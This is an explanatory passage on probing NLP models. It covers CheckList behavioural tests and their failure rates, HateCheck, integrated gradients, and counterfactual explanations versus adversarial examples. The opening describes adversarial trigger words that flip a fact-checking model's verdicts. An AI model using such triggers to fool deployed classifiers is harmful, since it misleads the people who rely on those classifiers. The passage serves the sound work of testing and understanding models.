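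A stricter condition is that the trigger must preserve the input's meaning. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) applied this condition to triggers for a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. The ordinary search for one-word triggers often returned words like "nothing" and "nobody", which reverse the claim's meaning. The researchers therefore added a second model that rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and searched for words that caused the fact-checking model to make errors while keeping the similarity rating high.

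Triggers were much less effective when they had to preserve the claim's meaning. On claims that the evidence supports, the fact-checker's F1 was 0.94 without a trigger. Ordinary triggers designed to produce a "refutes" verdict lowered it to 0.06 on average, while the meaning-preserving ones lowered it only to 0.70. Much of the ordinary triggers' success on these claims therefore probably came from changing what the claims said.

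Atanasova and colleagues then had GPT-2 write new claims that included the trigger words and were based on the evidence. The fact-checker got one of these wrong, "Henricus Van't Hoff was already awarded the Nobel Prize", where "already" is the trigger and the evidence supports the claim. On 156 such claims, written with the meaning-preserving triggers, the fact-checker's F1 was 0.64, compared with 0.87 on the original claims. The new claims read like ordinary sentences, but each one fits only its own piece of evidence, so the attack is no longer a single phrase that works on every input.

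## How does a behavioural test suite work, and what did CheckList find?

A behavioural test checks whether a model's outputs for a certain kind of input meet an expectation stated beforehand. HANS does this for three shortcuts in one task. CheckList is a method for writing such tests for almost any language task, with software that speeds up the work. The CheckList paper, by Ribeiro and colleagues, won the best overall paper award at ACL 2020, the leading NLP conference.

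The method starts from an empty grid. Each row is a capability, meaning something that a model needs to handle in order to do its task, and each column is a type of test:

- A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple labelled examples that checks one behaviour.
- An invariance test (INV) applies a label-preserving perturbation and expects the same prediction.
- A directional expectation test (DIR) applies a perturbation and expects the prediction to move in a stated way.

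The tester tries to write at least one test for each cell, but some cells stay empty because no sensible test fits. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities as a minimum.

| Capability | What it covers | Example of an expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "That is a private aircraft" is neutral |
| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms and categories | Becoming "more optimistic" means the same as becoming "less pessimistic" |
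| Robustness | Typos and irrelevant changes | Misspelling "thanks" as "thakns" leaves a tweet's sentiment the same |
| Named entities | People and places | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" leaves a tweet's sentiment the same |
| Fairness | Descriptions of social groups | "I am a black woman" is neutral |
| Time | The order of events | Eating before 10pm is not the same as eating after 10pm |
| Negation | "Not", "didn't" and the like | "The food is not poor" is positive or neutral |
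| Coreference | Whom a pronoun refers to | With Melissa and Antonio in the text, "he" is Antonio |
| Semantic role labelling | Who does what to whom | If Richard bothers Elizabeth, she is the one bothered |
| Logic | Symmetry and consistency | If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A |

Testers should add capabilities of their own and have to work out the expectations separately for each task. For example, changing the country in a tweet shouldn't affect its sentiment. But if two duplicate questions ask about the population of England, changing "England" to "Turkey" in only one of them means they are no longer duplicates.

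### What the method takes from software testing

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. For example, a unit test for a function that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit might check that it returns 32 for 0 and 212 for 100. CheckList's minimum functionality test (MFT) is the equivalent for an NLP model. The model has no separate component for negation that a tester could run by itself, so CheckList tests capabilities instead.

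CheckList also adopts black-box testing, so people can write tests without knowing how a model works, run them on commercial services whose models are secret, and reuse them on other models.

INV and DIR tests come from metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) as a way to test programs whose output is hard to check. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If it reports a distance of 34 from c to a in a large network, nobody can tell whether that is right without solving the problem again. But if every link works in both directions, the distance from a to c must also be 34, so the tester can swap the two points and run the program again. The tester can also pick any stop b on the reported route and check that the distances from c to b and from b to a add up to 34. Chen and colleagues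 planted a bug in such a program, and these checks exposed it without anyone having worked out the right distance.

Software engineers use the word "oracle" for whatever tells them if an output is correct. In most machine learning the oracle is a set of human labels. Metamorphic testing replaces it with a relation between outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write this as

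R_i(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_o(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f is the model, x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, R_i is a relation between the inputs and R_o is the relation that should then hold between the outputs. For instance, R_i could be "x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁" and R_o could be "the outputs are the same". In one of their tests, GPT-4 labelled an NLI example "neutral" and a paraphrase of it "entailment". At least one of the two labels must be wrong if the paraphrase is a good one, and the test shows this without anyone knowing which.

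The main advantage is that testing takes less human effort. A person only has to write the relation once, and a program can then apply it to any number of unlabelled texts, as Terragni points out in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The disadvantage is that a model can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, a sentiment classifier that calls every text positive would pass every invariance test.

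These tests can also raise false alarms, because relations in language are less exact than relations between distances. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of the tests. When they checked 937 violations by hand, only about 60% were real errors. The rest were false alarms, for example because the paraphrase or typo had changed the meaning, or because the two outputs were worded differently but both acceptable. If the same share held for all the violations, the true rate would be about 11%. Checking by hand is as important here as it was for the paraphrases behind SEARs.

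### One test of each type

Suppose that a team wants to test a sentiment model that an airline uses on tweets.

For an MFT on negation, the team starts from a sentence such as "I didn't love the food" and turns it into a template:

I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}.

It then lists words for each slot. With "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing, the program combines every option with every other and produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences. Ten options per slot would give 1,000. The expected label for all of them is "negative", and the failure rate is

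failure rate = number of cases that break the expectation / number of cases

If the model labels 9 of the 12 sentences positive or neutral, its failure rate is 75%. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test with this template, Google's sentiment service failed 76.4% of the cases. The variety is useful because a model may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I". However, the template also repeats any mistake in the expected label across many sentences. One could argue that "I can't say I love the food" is lukewarm rather than negative, in which case half of the 12 labels are doubtful.

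An INV test on named entities swaps one place name for another in real tweets, which need no labels. For example, "I miss the #nerdbird in San Jose" becomes "I miss the #nerdbird in Denver". A model's probabilities nearly always shift a little after such a change, so in CheckList an INV case fails only if the predicted label changes and the probability also moves by more than 0.1.

A second rule defines "neutral" for models trained only on positive and negative examples. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a prediction as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between 1/3 and 2/3. The invented cases below show how the two rules work together.

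| Probability of "positive" before | After | Label before | Label after | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.72 | positive | positive | 0.18 | pass |
| 0.69 | 0.64 | positive | neutral | 0.05 | pass |
| 0.72 | 0.55 | positive | neutral | 0.17 | fail |

The model's prediction for the first tweet moves further than its prediction for the second, but the label stays the same. The second tweet's label changes, but only because the prediction was already close to the boundary between two labels. Only the third tweet counts as a failure, so the published INV failure rates use a fairly lenient criterion.

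For a DIR test on vocabulary, the team adds "You are lame." to the end of each tweet. They don't need to know how positive the tweet was, because the addition shouldn't make it more positive. A case fails if the sentiment score rises by more than 0.1, so a rise from 0.30 to 0.35 passes and one from 0.30 to 0.45 fails. The expectation is weak, because a model that ignored the added sentence would pass.

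Part of the grid for Google's service looked like this, with failure rates in per cent:

| Capability | MFT | INV | DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0 | 16.2 | 34.6 |
| Named entities | 0.0 | 20.8 | no test |
| Negation | 76.4 | no test | no test |

The row for named entities shows why it helps to use more than one type of test. The service made no mistakes on the simple labelled sentences, but swapping in a new place name changed its prediction on about a fifth of the real tweets.

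### Filling the slots

Templates save typing, but the tester still has to think of words to fill them. CheckList suggests words using a masked language model, which is trained to guess a hidden word from the words around it. For example, when the tester writes "I really {mask} the flight", RoBERTa returns words such as "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester then sorts them into positive, negative and neutral lists, which can be reused in other templates.

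The sorting is necessary because a word can fit a sentence and reverse its meaning. In an example included with the *CheckList* software (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), a tester wants alternatives to "good" in "This is a good movie." The first five suggestions are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". The tester can skip the sorting when the missing word doesn't affect the label. For example, "This is a good {mask}" yields "idea", "sign" and "thing", and the sentence is positive with any of them. RoBERTa tends to suggest words that are common in the context, so the tester still has to supply unusual phrasings.

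The software also comes with lists of names, cities, nationalities and religions, and functions that add typos, swap names or insert a "not". The names come from Wikidata, so they lean towards the names of people with Wikipedia articles.

### What the sentiment tests found

Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList on three commercial sentiment services in November 2019 and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa models that they had trained on SST-2's film reviews. These models scored 92.7% and 94.8%, respectively, on SST-2's held-out sentences. Most of the sentiment tests had 500 cases.

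The published tables show a selection of tests with high failure rates, so their average is not the model's error rate, even on simple sentences. The table below gives failure rates in per cent for a smaller selection of these tests.

| Example or perturbation | Expected | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | positive | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
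| "That is a private aircraft." | neutral | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "The food is not poor." | positive or neutral | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | positive or neutral | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | negative | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it." | positive | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
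| "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | negative | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| Add a random link or user name | same label | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add an insult such as "You are lame." | not more positive | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

The commercial services handled some negations when "not" was next to the sentiment word. They failed almost every case when the negation came at the end of the sentence or when a few neutral words separated it from the sentiment word. These failures are consistent with a model that relies heavily on words like "awful" and "great" and connects them to a negation only when it is nearby. That can't fully explain the behaviour of RoBERTa, which got most of the sentences ending in "but it wasn't" right.

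The high rates for BERT and RoBERTa on the neutral sentence mean much less, because neither model had seen a neutral example in training. The researchers created the category afterwards with their one-third rule. The two research models did better than all three services on almost every test that didn't depend on "neutral". Ribeiro and colleagues found this surprising, because the companies advertised their services for social media and regularly improved them with customer feedback, while the research models had learned from film reviews.

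Held-out accuracy did not reveal BERT's trouble with negation. About 18% of the sentences in the SST-2 validation set contain a negation, and BERT labelled 91.5% of those correctly. Many of these sentences probably contain other clues to the right answer that the short test sentences lack.

A fairness test filled the first slot of the template "I am a {PROTECTED} {NOUN}" with words for nationality, religion, sexuality and similar attributes. The commercial services always predicted "neutral". BERT always predicted "negative" for "black", "atheist", "gay" and "lesbian", and "positive" for "Asian" and "straight". BERT was not trained with a neutral label, but that can't explain why it treated the groups differently.

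### Duplicate questions and word order

BERT and RoBERTa scored 91.1% and 91.3% on QQP, above human accuracy on that benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues then tested them on pairs of simple questions, many with the same words in a different order. The figures are again failure rates in per cent.

| Pair of questions | Correct label | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Nicole related to Heather?" / "Is Heather related to Nicole?" | duplicate | 81.8 | 100.0 |
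| "Is Sean hurting Ethan?" / "Is Ethan hurting Sean?" | not duplicate | 71.4 | 100.0 |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | duplicate | 65.8 | 98.6 |
| "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" / "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" | not duplicate | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| "…do you think he would reject her?" / "…do you think she would reject him?" | not duplicate | 79.0 | 96.6 |
| "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" / "Is it unhealthy to eat before 10pm?" | not duplicate | 98.0 | 34.4 |
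| Someone's life "before becoming an agent" / "after becoming an agent" | not duplicate | 100.0 | 0.0 |

Word overlap may well be part of the problem, but it can't explain these results alone. A model that ignored word order and relied on shared words, like the NLI models on HANS, would probably call all of the first four pairs duplicates. It would then pass the first and third tests and fail the other two, whereas RoBERTa failed nearly every case in all four.

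The last two rows show that BERT and RoBERTa differ by 0.2 percentage points on held-out questions but by 100 points on the before-and-after questions about becoming an agent.

Perturbing real questions from the dataset gave lower failure rates than the templates did. Swapping two letters changed 18.2% of BERT's predictions and 12.0% of RoBERTa's. When the researchers changed a name in only one of two duplicate questions, so that one was about Donald Trump and the other about John Green, the models still called about a third of the pairs duplicates (35.1% and 30.1%). Reversing the order of the two questions, which shouldn't affect a duplicate detector at all, changed 4.4% and 2.2% of the predictions.

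### Reading comprehension: he, she and the doctor

The third model was a large version of BERT trained on SQuAD, with an F1 of 93.2. It failed every case in the simplest coreference test. Given "Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist, and she is an adviser" and asked who is a journalist, it answered "Melissa". It also failed every case with "his" and "her", every case with "the former" and "the latter", and every case with a negation in the question, such as "Who is not an actor?"

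On some other tests, the model failed only some cases: 20.0% of simple comparisons ("Victoria is younger than Dylan. Who is less young?"), 60.8% of questions about who did what to whom, and 82.9% of questions about who became something first or last. Adding an irrelevant sentence to a real SQuAD paragraph, a much easier test than AddSent, changed its answer in 9.8% of cases.

These template paragraphs are far shorter than anything in SQuAD, and Ribeiro and colleagues conceded in a talk that this makes some failures unsurprising. But they argued that the lack of such short paragraphs is a fault of the dataset, since people do write short texts. How far results from templates carry over to ordinary text is a separate question.

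One test also uncovered a gender bias. The paragraph was "{P1} is not a {PROF}, {P2} is", and the question was "Who is a {PROF}?" The correct answer is always the second person. Ribeiro and colleagues put a man's name in one slot and a woman's in the other, then swapped them.

| Profession | Correct answer | Model's wrong answer | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | the woman | the man | 89.1 |
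| Doctor | the man | the woman | 3.2 |
| Secretary | the woman | the man | 4.0 |
| Secretary | the man | the woman | 60.5 |

The sentences in the four rows differ only in the names and the profession, so the difference in the model's performance has to come from those. If the model had only failed to process "not", it would have done about equally badly in all four rows. Over a mix of names and professions, the model failed 67.5% of the cases in which the paragraph contained a negation, and that average alone would look like an ordinary weakness with "not".

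### Do testers find more with CheckList?

The researchers who invented the method had found all of these failures, so they also studied what happened when other people used it.

Ribeiro and colleagues first invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model on public benchmarks, on its own test sets for phenomena such as negation and emojis, and on examples from customers' complaints. The researchers explained CheckList without showing the team their existing tests. The team came up with roughly 30 tests, about half of them MFTs, and had time to implement about 20. Some were new to the researchers, including one for hashtags such as "#IHateYou" and another for implicit negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team also thought of sentences like "There was no AC", which readers recognise as a complaint only if they know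 that people expect air conditioning.

The team reported many previously unknown bugs, which it planned to fix in the next version, and said that the session had covered negation more thoroughly than its existing benchmark. This is encouraging for a mature product, but it is one team's account. It doesn't include a count of the bugs or a comparison with five hours of testing by other means. The researchers also helped to implement the tests, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft's own research division.

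In the second study, eighteen people with at least a graduate course in NLP or similar experience, eight from industry and ten from universities, each spent two hours testing BERT on duplicate-question detection. Six people, the control group, got no guidance beyond the task. Another six got short descriptions of the capabilities, and the last six got the descriptions and the tools for templates and word suggestions. Participants rated each failure they found from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). The last row of the table counts tests that scored at least 3, meaning a bug worth investigating and fixing. All figures are averages per person.

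| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198 ± 96 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

People with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs as people without guidance. Most of the gain seems to come from the list of capabilities, a single page of text that raised the average from 2.2 to 5.5 bugs. Adding templates multiplied the number of cases per test by about 40 but raised the average by only 0.7 bugs, a difference too small to establish with six people per group. Without the list, participants mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms, and never tested things like time or coreference.

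The templates may still be more useful than this suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that people in the two groups without templates sometimes tested the right idea, such as negation, but missed the bug because they tried too few sentences.

The study has limits besides its size. Participants wrote only MFTs, so it doesn't show how easily people can write invariance or directional tests. They also rated the severity of the bugs they found, though inflated ratings are less of a worry because someone else, who had written no tests, rated the bugs again and reached nearly the same totals. The study counted tests that revealed a bug, so two tests that exposed the same weakness would count twice, which favours whoever writes more tests.

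### HateCheck: a suite for content moderation

CheckList's ten capabilities are general, so a team deciding whether to use a particular model needs tests for its own purpose. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built such a suite, *HateCheck*, for models that detect hate speech, which they defined as abuse aimed at a protected group or at people for belonging to one.

Röttger and colleagues took more care over what to test in HateCheck, their test suite for hate speech detection, than Ribeiro and colleagues did in CheckList. Röttger's team read earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had no technical background, but they had seen moderation systems go wrong, and most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that systems flag counter-speech, in which someone quotes a hateful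 remark to criticise it.

The researchers drew 59 candidate functions from the interviews and the literature. They dropped those that needed images, other languages or the context of a conversation, and those where people disagree about the right label. They dropped humour because of such disagreement, with one interviewee calling it "a value judgment thing". That left 29 functions, 18 for kinds of hate and 11 for harmless text that resembles it. Each harmless case is a minimal change to a hateful one. For example, "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants", and a model that reacts only to the word "immigrants" can't label both correctly.

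The team wrote 3,901 cases, most of them from 460 templates, and had five trained annotators label each one. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The team discarded the other 22 and all other cases from the same templates, leaving 3,728.

They tested two BERT models, one trained on about 25,000 tweets and the other on about 100,000, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat. The table gives accuracy in per cent, so here higher is better.

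| Cases | Number | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful | 2,563 | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All non-hateful | 1,165 | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Whole suite | 3,728 | 63.2 | 60.2 | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| Swearing without hate | 100 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 133 | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
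| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group itself | 81 | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | 173 | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |

The score for the whole suite is nearly useless. About 69% of the cases are hateful, so a program that always answered "hateful" would beat both BERT models. SiftNinja's 96.2% on negated hate is also uninformative, because it labelled nearly everything harmless, including 91% of the hateful cases.

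Perspective was the best of the four overall but the worst on negated hate and counter-speech. Both BERT models and Perspective could tell hateful swearing from harmless swearing, so they weren't simply reacting to rude words. But they mostly failed when another part of the sentence reversed the meaning of a hateful phrase. A platform that used them would tend to remove posts by people who argue against hate.

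The result for reclaimed slurs is weaker evidence than 81 cases would normally provide, because the cases cover only five slurs and a model usually got nearly all or nearly none of the cases for a given slur right. SiftNinja, for instance, scored 18.5% by getting every case right for one slur and none for the other four.

The templates have a slot for the target group, so Röttger and colleagues could also compare accuracy on sentences that differ only in whom they mention. The BERT model trained on less data classified 34.9% of the sentences about women correctly, and between 69% and 74% for each of the other six groups. The model trained on more data was least accurate on sentences about disabled people, at 37.1%, compared with 71.0% for the first model. The two models have the same architecture, so the researchers attributed the difference to the training data. Perspective was around 80%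 accurate for every group.

Other languages need their own hate speech tests because slurs and spelling tricks don't translate. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the suite to ten languages, with 27 functions for each except Mandarin, which has 25. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent, and it replaces some spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin with ones that suit their scripts.

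## How does finding a limitation differ from explaining a prediction?

Suppose a sentiment model labels "The food is not poor." as negative. Its developers can use adversarial and behavioural probes to look for other sentences on which it makes the same mistake. If they want to know why the model labelled this sentence as negative, they need a local explanation. A common form is an attribution, which scores each input word by its contribution to the prediction.

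### Scoring the words of one sentence

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, is a well-known attribution method. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) used it to study question-answering models in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* The method compares the input with a baseline, an input that carries no information, such as an empty text. It moves from the baseline to the input in small steps and computes the gradient of the model's output at each one. The score of part i adds up these gradients along the way:

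IG_i(x, x′) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ] dα

Here F is the model's probability for the output in question, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Integrated gradients uses gradients to score the words already in the input, whereas the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues uses them to choose new words.

The scores add up to the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline. A part of the input that never affects the output gets a score of zero, and two parts that play interchangeable roles get equal scores.

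As an example, take an invented model that reacts to only two words. It gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 if neither word is present, 0.9 if the text contains "poor" without "not", 0.5 if it contains "not" without "poor", and 0.8 if it contains both. If p and n are 1 when "poor" and "not" are present and 0 when they are absent, this formula fits all four values:

F = 0.5 + 0.4p − 0.1np

On the way from the empty text to "The food is not poor.", p and n both equal α. The gradient for "poor" is 0.4 − 0.1α, which averages 0.35. The gradient for "not" is −0.1α, which averages −0.05. So "poor" gets a score of +0.35, "not" gets −0.05, and the other words get 0. The sum is 0.30, the difference between 0.8 for the sentence and 0.5 for the empty text. (In a real model, each word is a list of hundreds of numbers, and the word's score is the sum of their scores.)

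The developers can conclude that "poor" pushed the model towards "negative" and that "not" did little to hold it back.

### Testing the same mistake

To find out whether the model has a general problem with negation, the developers need more sentences and an expected answer. They fill the template "The {THING} is not {ADJECTIVE}." with five things and four adjectives ("bad", "awful", "dreadful" and "poor"), and expect "positive" or "neutral" for all 20 sentences. Suppose a real model, with the same scores for "not" and "poor" as the invented one, fails none of the five sentences with "bad", two with "awful", four with "dreadful" and all five with "poor". Its failure rate is 11/20, or 55%, which is about the same as that of Google's sentiment service on the CheckList test with this kind of sentence.

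The developers might have concluded from the low attribution score for "not" that the model largely ignores the word, but the test shows that the model handles "not bad" correctly. The attribution was accurate for the sentence it explained but did not cover other sentences. It also could not show that the prediction was wrong, because it is calculated without the correct label.

The failure rate, however, does not show the cause. The model may have learned "not bad" as a fixed phrase, or "bad" may be such a weak signal that even a weak "not" outweighs it. These two causes need different repairs. An attribution for "The food is not bad." could help distinguish them, since "bad" should get a low score if it is a weak signal. Neither method shows which training examples led to this behaviour.

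| | Explaining a prediction | Finding a limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Why did the model give this output for this input? | On what inputs does the model go wrong? |
| What the researcher studies | One prediction | Usually a class of inputs |
| Is a correct answer needed? | No | Yes, or at least a relation that the outputs should satisfy |
| What counts as success | The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its output | Others can reproduce the failure, and the expectation is sound |
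| What a developer can do with the result | Form a guess about the cause, or review a disputed decision | Decide whether to release the model, collect training examples, compare versions |

An explanation is much harder to verify than a failure. Anyone who doubts a failure can run the input again and argue about the expected label, but attributions have no similar check. In the invented model, deleting "not" raises the probability of "negative" from 0.8 to 0.9, so a method that scores words by deleting them would give "not" −0.1, twice the score from integrated gradients. Both scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Integrated gradients divides the joint effect of the two words between them, whereas deletion assigns all of it to whichever word is deleted.

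*Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) notes that different attribution methods tend to give inconsistent scores for the same input and model, and finds that some favour particular words or positions. Asking people which words matter doesn't settle the disagreement, because a model may rely on words that no person would choose. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a better check is to plant a shortcut in the training data, confirm that the model uses it, and see whether the attribution method ranks the planted words near the top.

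### Can a probe be an explanation?

Some researchers count methods that find limitations as explanations. In their survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) define interpretability as the ability to explain a model in terms that people understand, and sort methods by what they communicate. Local explanations cover a single observation, class explanations cover one output label, and global explanations cover some aspect of the whole model. They classify HotFlip and the single paraphrases behind SEARs as local explanations, because an adversarial example shows what would break one prediction. They classify SEARs themselves as global explanations, because these rules summarise part of the model's behaviour, and put behavioural probes for linguistic information in the same category. Wallace and colleagues also present universal triggers as both an attack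 and a tool for interpretation.

*BehaviorBox* (2025) describes CheckList in similar terms. It treats a relationship between an input feature, such as negation, and the resulting prediction as an explanation of the system's behaviour.

This is a reasonable use of the word. "The model gets questions wrong when they begin with 'Which'" explains an individual error by placing it under a general pattern, just as "metal expands when it is hot" explains a stuck door. But the pattern doesn't show what happens inside the model or why the pattern holds. Madsen and colleagues' scheme also classifies methods by the form of their output, so it can put a probe and an attribution under the same heading even though only the probe depends on a correct answer.

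### Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

Adversarial and behavioural probes overlap most with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter and colleagues proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. For example, a bank could tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that the model would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000.

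In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. To find either one for an input x, a program solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′ ≠ y

where f is the model, y its output for x, y′ a different output, and d a measure of distance between inputs. In their view, the two differ only in what the input features mean. People understand a change in income but learn nothing from a change in the brightness of scattered pixels.

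Wachter and colleagues had already noticed the similarity and gave other reasons for distinguishing the two. They argued that adversarial methods use unsuitable distance measures, which spread a change thinly over many features, and that the altered images could not occur in reality. Browne and Swift answer that some attacks change a single pixel and still explain nothing, and that altered images have fooled models even after someone printed and photographed them.

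Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when the methods give the same result in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. They assumed that the model is roughly linear near the input, so that its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights of the features. The method of Wachter and colleagues minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ d(x, x′)

where s is the score it aims for and λ sets the price of moving away from x. An attack called DeepFool instead looks for the shortest step that changes the sign of the score. If s is 0 and the settings make the counterfactual method land exactly on the boundary between the two decisions, both methods change x by

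δ = −( f(x) / ‖w‖² ) w

Suppose a loan model approves applicants with a score above 0, its weights for two features are (3, 4), and an applicant scores −5. Then ‖w‖² is 3² + 4² = 25, and the change δ is 5/25 × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8). This raises the score by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, to the boundary at 0. One program would present the change as advice to the applicant and the other as an attack on the bank. Pawelczyk and colleagues studied tabular data from areas such as lending and criminal justice, not text, and their exact results depend on the linear approximation.

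In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) objects to the claim that the two are equivalent. A model that classified every handwritten digit correctly would have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals. For an image of a 3, a program could find the most similar image that the model calls a 9. That image would be a counterfactual but not an adversarial example, because it really would be a 9.

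Freiesleben therefore gives them separate definitions:

- A counterfactual to x is an input c with f(c) ≠ f(x) for which d(c, x) is as small as possible.
- An adversarial example to x is an input a with f(a) ≠ f(x) and d(a, x) < ε, where f(a) also differs from the true label of a.

The definitions differ on distance as well as on the true label. An adversarial example only needs to be within some distance ε of the original input, but a counterfactual should be as close to it as possible, because unnecessary changes are misleading. If a higher salary would have been enough to get the loan, an example that also changes the applicant's gender wrongly suggests that gender mattered. Freiesleben considers this difference less essential, since an example that is slightly too far from the input may still explain something.

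The most defensible difference between finding a limitation and explaining a prediction is the role of the true label. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that two search procedures can return the same point, but neither procedure checks whether the model is right about that point. In the negation example, replacing "poor" with "bad" in "The food is not poor." changes the model's output from wrong to right. The new sentence helps to explain the error, but it is not an adversarial example. The reverse edit, from "bad" to "poor", produces a sentence that helps to explain the prediction and is also an adversarial example. A program can find both edits, but only someone who knows what the sentences mean can tell which one exposes a failure.

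Browne and Swift's criterion works less well for text than for images, because anyone can understand a change from "movie" to "film", yet the change can still expose an error. Browne and Swift also point out that some decisions, such as a bank model's decision about who gets a loan, have no correct answer apart from the decision itself. Freiesleben's distinction is hard to apply to such decisions because it is unclear what would count as an error.

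### Do explanations help people find faults?

Developers would have less need for probes if explanations reliably revealed a model's faults. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested whether they do by planting faults in image classifiers. For one fault, they trained a model on images that showed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. When the images contained no animal, the model told the backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background as a shortcut.

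The attributions did point to the background. The researchers compared the attributions from 15 methods with the one expected from a model relying on the background. They used a similarity measure on which identical images score 1, and the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. On a stricter comparison, which ignored how the model weighted different parts of the background, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1.

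The methods did worse on other faults. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the attributions for those images looked much like those from a model trained on the correct labels (similarity scores of 0.73 to 0.99). Several methods also produced nearly the same attributions after the researchers randomized the weights in the model's upper layers.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw images, predictions and attributions, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three attribution methods.

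| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

With integrated gradients, the model that relied on the background got the same median rating as the sound model. With the other two methods it got lower ratings, but some people still recommended it, even though most said the attribution had not highlighted what they expected. They were firmer in rejecting the model trained with wrong labels, and gave its predictions as the main reason. They were judging it by its visible errors, which is also how a probe works. The researchers caution that most people know something about dogs and might rely more on attributions in a field they don't know.

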